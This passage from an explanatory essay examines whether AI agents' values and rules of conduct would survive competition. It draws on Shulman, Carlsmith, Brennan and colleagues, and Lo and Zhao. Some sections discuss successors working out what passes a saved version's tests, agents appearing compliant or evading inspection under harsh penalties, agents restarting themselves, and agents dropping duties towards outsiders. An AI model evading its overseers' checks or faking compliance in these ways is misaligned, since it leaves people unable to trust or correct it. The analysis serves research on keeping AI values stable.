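In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an agent with almost any long-term goal could avoid most of this disadvantage by multiplying first and using its resources for that goal later. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. He thought the Eudaimonians could spread almost as fast as the Locusts if they waited to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies within range.

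He also estimated how much the Eudaimonians' goal would slow them down. Both civilisations would send out probes that build more probes, each carrying an enormous amount of data for navigation and manufacturing. An instruction about what to do at the end might add one part in a billion to that data. Since the rest of the probe would be far heavier than its data storage, Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow travel by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the variation due to luck.

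Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable, so selection has limited time to act. In endless space, even a difference of a trillionth would eventually decide the race. If Shulman is right, a goal that an agent can postpone is under almost no selection during the race, because agents with and without it behave nearly identically.

The argument fails for values that an agent can't postpone. An agent can put off making art for a million years, but it can't lie in the meantime and still be honest. Hendrycks's side-constraints, such as never breaking the law, can't be postponed either, and neither can concern for people who are alive now. The strategy therefore protects goals about what the world should eventually contain much better than rules about how to treat others until then.

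It also requires the competition to end. In Shulman's example, the competition ends when no unclaimed galaxies remain within reach. Competition between companies for customers and computers on Earth may never end, and an agent that started spending while its rivals were still reinvesting would lose share at the rate in the table.

Carlsmith describes other ways the Eudaimonians could fall behind. One is that the "strategy-stealing assumption" could fail. This is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and an agent that wants to use the galaxy for something can't copy that strategy without giving up what it wants. Locusts might also attack, and a civilisation that had stopped to build happy lives would have to divert resources to weapons.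 The outcome depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space, which nobody knows. One reader of the talk thought defence was about 80% likely to have the advantage.

An agent that waits must also keep its goal until the waiting ends. Shulman thought this would be much easier for computers than for animals.

### Copying a value exactly

Computers can store a file with almost no errors by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose a model's weights take up ten trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A single copy would acquire about ten million errors between checks. With three copies, a program can restore each bit to the value that at least two copies share, so an error survives only if the same bit flips in two copies, which would happen to about 30 bits. With five copies, the same bit would have to flip in three of them,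 and about one error would survive per 10,000 checks.

These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A software bug or an intruder that altered all five in the same way would defeat the vote. Still, the method can make accidental damage far rarer than in any living thing, and storing more copies can make it rarer still.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work that people can) would make it technologically possible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values perfectly. They also argue that people could build institutions run by such AI that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call this lock-in. If they are right, mutation accumulation would not threaten an AI value whose holders took care to preserve it.

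But their claim is about what would be possible, and developers of competing agents keep retraining them, editing their instructions and giving them new tools, because an agent that never changed would soon lose customers to better ones. Error correction protects a file from accidental changes, but it doesn't prevent the side effects of these deliberate ones.

If each revision has a 1% chance of destroying a value, the chance that the value survives 50 revisions is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At one revision a week, 50 revisions would take less than a year. This is the formula for neutral decay, with revisions in place of generations, and the 1% loss rate is 10,000 times that of a typical gene, which is one in a million per generation.

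The danger would be smaller if an agent's values were in a separate file that developers could copy exactly while changing everything else. A language model's skills and dispositions share the same weights, but its written instructions are separate, and developers can copy them word for word to a new model. The new model might still interpret them differently.

In reply to a similar objection, Shulman has argued that error correction also keeps the original program available to evaluate later versions. A saved version of an agent could test every successor and reject those that had lost the value. If it caught nine losses in ten, the chance of loss per revision would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the value would survive 50 revisions 95% of the time. But the saved version would catch only the kinds of change it tested for. It would also judge less reliably as its successors grew more capable,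 especially if they could work out what would pass its tests.

Developers can also restore a lost value, whereas mutation almost never restores a gene that has lost many DNA letters. Suppose each revision destroys the value in 1% of the agents that still have it, and developers restore it in 10% of those that don't. The share of agents with the value then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, as long as developers keep checking for the loss.

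### Agents that notice what they are losing

Unlike bacteria, an AI agent might notice that its latest revision had made it care less about something. It would have a reason to reverse the revision, because successors that no longer want that thing will probably bring about less of it. An agent with foresight could therefore preserve a value that has no present use.

An agent has to judge a change to its values by the values it has at the time. After a revision has made it indifferent to honesty, it may examine itself carefully and see no reason to object. The agent therefore has to judge the revision before it takes effect, or a saved earlier version has to judge it. The agent can also lose its disposition to check, in the same way as any other, and then nothing in the agent will protect its other values.

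Checking also takes resources. Carlsmith suggests that agents that don't mind what their descendants value could have an advantage, because they wouldn't spend resources on preventing drift. A careful agent spends time on tests and also turns down some improvements. Suppose each revision makes agents 5% more efficient, and a careful lineage rejects one revision in ten because the change might alter its values. After 50 revisions, it has made 45 of the improvements and is about 22% less efficient than a rival that accepted them all. If efficiency determines how fast they grow, the careful lineage would then halve in size relative to its rival in fewer than five of the rival's doublings.

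The careless rival's descendants might want something quite different from what it wanted, so by its original standards it would have won nothing. Its lineage could still take over, even if every agent in it would have been horrified by the result, because selection doesn't require the winners to achieve their ancestors' aims.

Two things could reduce the disadvantage of testing revisions for damage to an agent's values. Some revisions also damage useful abilities, so the same tests could save a lineage from those losses. Competing agents might also agree to test their revisions, so that none gains an advantage by skipping the tests. Neither would help much if a rare careless lineage could improve far faster than the others.

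### What the environment rewards

The cases so far involve values that give an agent no competitive benefit. In many settings, though, customers, owners or regulators will at least sometimes reward agents that follow rules of conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how much good conduct would survive in such settings.

In their model, every copy of an agent faces the same situation and chooses between completing its task and obeying a rule that conflicts with it. An assistant might have to decide whether to send someone a confidential document. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies in the next generation, and the others leave none. If the environment rewards the task with probability *p*, and a share *f* of the copies choose the task, the lineage's average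 growth rate per generation is

*I*(*f*) = log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when *f* = *p*, meaning that its copies take each action as often as the environment rewards it. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and good conduct 20% of the time. A copy that always chose the task would succeed 80% of the time, while one that followed the 80/20 mixture would succeed only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But if every copy chose the task, the lineage would disappear the first time the environment rewarded conduct. If each successful copy leaves two offspring (*m* = 2), a lineage that splits 80/20 grows by an average of about 21% per generation, and one that splits evenly doesn't grow at all.

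The result suggests that a rule of conduct can survive even if it usually puts an agent at a disadvantage, as long as breaking it is occasionally disastrous for all copies at once. It also implies that a rule the environment never rewards should disappear completely.

Both predictions depend on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy had its own customer, and the customers judged independently, about 80% of the copies that chose the task would succeed in every generation, and copies that always chose it would multiply fastest. If all copies shared the risk in half the generations, growth would be fastest with 88% of them choosing the task. A scandal that led a regulator to withdraw a model would affect every copy, whereas a disappointed customer would affect only one, so competition for individual customers would do less to preserve a rule that they seldom reward.

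Brennan and colleagues then compared different kinds of agent. One kind gives fixed weights to the task and the rule. If the task has any weight, the agent becomes more likely to break the rule as the task becomes more valuable, and almost certain to break it if the task is valuable enough. Another kind learns by counting how often the environment has rewarded each action in each situation. With enough experience, it comes to match what humans reward, a process Brennan and colleagues call socialization.

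Later training can undo socialization. Suppose an agent has met a situation *n* times, and humans have never rewarded it for completing the task there. Developers then put it in a test environment that rewards only completing the task. If the agent began with no preference, half its copies will choose the task after another *n* exposures, but some will choose it much earlier. An evaluator who checks one copy's decision at each exposure will more likely than not see a copy choose the task within about √(2*n* ln 2) exposures.

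| Exposures to human rewards | Task-only exposures until half the copies break the rule | Task-only exposures until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The numbers in the last column get even smaller when many copies run at once. With 100 copies, an agent with 1,000 earlier exposures would probably break the rule within four more exposures. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience loses its training even faster. If each exposure moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven task-only exposures would reverse its behaviour, however long humans trained it.

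Brennan and colleagues tested whether small neural networks would behave the same way. The networks went through 20,000 generations of human rewards, encountering each of 144 situations about 139 times, and then 3,000 generations in which only the task earned a reward. After each new observation, some networks trained on their whole history and others trained only on that observation.

Of the networks that learned to predict which action would earn a reward, the one that kept its whole history broke firm rules 12% of the time after about 21 task-only exposures per situation. Those without a history broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four exposures. But when the task-only training came first, the network with a full history was slower to learn the rules. It still broke them about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations of human rewards, while the one without a history fell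 below 10% in about 30 generations.

Networks that learned by repeating their own rewarded actions behaved differently. They always obeyed firm rules in situations they had met in training, but when the task became twice as valuable as any in training, they broke the rules in 69% to 83% of cases. A perfect record in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence that an agent holds a value firmly.

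The researchers say that these small networks don't show how deployed language models would behave, and they propose an experiment to find out. They also assume that agents can't manipulate whoever hands out the rewards. Even if that's true, their model shows only that agents would learn what the environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to value.

A designer could instead build in a prohibition that no later training can change. In the model, this prevents every violation, but it is dangerous if the designer is wrong. If humans reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage that never takes it dies out after an average of 20 exposures.

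### Who hands out the rewards

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour agents that spend some of their resources on helping humans. Helping gives a lineage a competitive advantage only if people reliably favour that lineage in return. If helpful agents make people richer, and people then run more AI systems of every kind, agents that didn't help gain just as much.

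Helpfulness could survive competition if it helps a lineage of AI agents recover from failures. Copies that share weights and computers can all fail together, and people may need to restart them. If people restart helpful agents first, helping works like insurance, because the lineage gives up some growth in normal times but recovers better after a failure. A mixture of helpful and self-interested behaviour can then grow faster than either alone.

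The insurance loses its value if people often restart the wrong agents, or if agents learn to restart themselves. It can also lose value as the number of agents grows, because people can restart only so many. Checking which agents have been helpful takes effort, and the benefits may go to everyone, including people who never check. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the checking to others, and Lo and Zhao find that the human habit of rewarding helpful agents could disappear.

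### Values that pay their way

Some values may survive competition without anyone protecting them. Suppose an honest sale earns a trading agent 10 units, while cheating earns 30 but loses the customer for good. If a satisfied customer returns with probability δ each time, honesty earns an average of 10/(1 − δ) from that customer. This is more than 30 if δ is above two-thirds, so honest conduct would then spread.

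Copying could make reputation a weaker or stronger deterrent to cheating. A cheating agent might start again under a new name, so its reputation would matter less. But customers might distrust every copy of a model after one copy cheated them, so cheating would harm the lineage more than it would harm a single human trader.

Honest conduct can survive even if no agent values honesty, as with the trader that keeps its promises only while customers can check. For the value itself to survive, it needs some advantage over calculated honesty, and simplicity might be one. Suppose examining every deal for a safe opportunity to cheat costs an agent 0.5% of its income. If one deal in a thousand offers such an opportunity, and taking it earns an extra two deals' worth of income, the agent gains 0.2% from cheating and spends 0.5% looking for chances to do it. An agent that keeps its promises without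 looking for such opportunities does better. Cheap enough computing or frequent enough opportunities would reverse the result.

A value can also help its holder if others can see it. Lo and Zhao cite research showing that concern for others can survive when people can observe and return it, or when those who have it mostly deal with each other. An agent could show a partner its instructions or even its weights, which no human can do. But engineers can't yet read an agent's values reliably from its weights, so partners would have to judge those values mostly by its behaviour.

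Carlsmith doubts that concern for the weak would follow from cooperation among equals, since an agent has no competitive reason to be kind to someone who can't retaliate or offer anything. He is more uncertain about consciousness. If any sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself is conscious, competition couldn't remove consciousness without removing useful intelligence, much as selection in Avida couldn't remove functions that shared all their instructions with a useful one. Bostrom's fear that consciousness might vanish from an efficient economy assumes that useful intelligence can exist without consciousness.

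### Duties that agents could leave to others

Agents might also stop performing duties that use up resources because other agents still perform them, as bacteria do under the Black Queen hypothesis. This is an inference from biology. The closest experiment with language-model agents is Willis and colleagues' public goods game, but contributors in that game received no more of the benefit than anyone else.

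Suppose agents have a duty to check trading partners for fraud, and checking takes 1% of an agent's income. An agent that doesn't check would lose 5% of its income to fraud if nobody else checked either. Checking also drives fraudsters away, so an agent that doesn't check loses only 5% × (1 − *x*) when a share *x* of agents check. Dropping the duty therefore raises an agent's income only when more than 80% of agents still check, so the population would settle at about 80% checkers.

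The duty survives here because the checker keeps part of the benefit, which becomes more valuable as checking becomes rarer. If the duty protects only outsiders, such as people whose private data an agent handles for someone else, an agent that drops it saves 1% whatever the others do, and gains nothing by resuming it, however rare it becomes. Each agent could also assume that others were still protecting the outsiders long after most had stopped. By this reasoning, competition would be most likely to remove duties towards people who have no influence over which agents multiply.

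### Limiting the competition

Coordination could protect even a value that puts agents at a competitive disadvantage, if every competitor had to accept the same disadvantage. Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that need different remedies. In an arms race, all sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they share an interest in an agreement that each can trust. The same is true of companies that would all like to spend more time testing their agents. But an agreement would not appeal to Locusts, which value the race itself. The remedy for them is to prevent anyone from creating such agents, or to stop them from growing powerful.

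A value is easier to enforce when acting on it costs little. Suppose a rule requires every agent to spend 1% of its income on protecting outsiders, and inspectors catch 10% of cheats each year. A fine of more than 10% of a year's income makes cheating unprofitable. If the rule required half of every agent's income, the fine would have to exceed five years' income, which many agents might be unable to pay.

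Inspectors can check what agents do more easily than what they value, and harsh penalties can make matters worse when the checks are unreliable. Lo and Zhao find that penalties favour genuine compliance only within a certain range. Agents ignore penalties that are too weak, while penalties that are too strong can make it more profitable to appear compliant or evade inspection than to comply. They also find that good behaviour established by control gradually disappears after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way.

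Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least against Locust-like values, but he finds the powers needed to enforce those limits frightening. Whoever could stop dangerous competitors from arising could also stop harmless ones, and might impose a stagnant or totalitarian order. The limits might also have to last as long as new competitors could arise. The technology that Finnveden and colleagues describe might make such lasting control possible, but it would preserve mistaken rules just as exactly.
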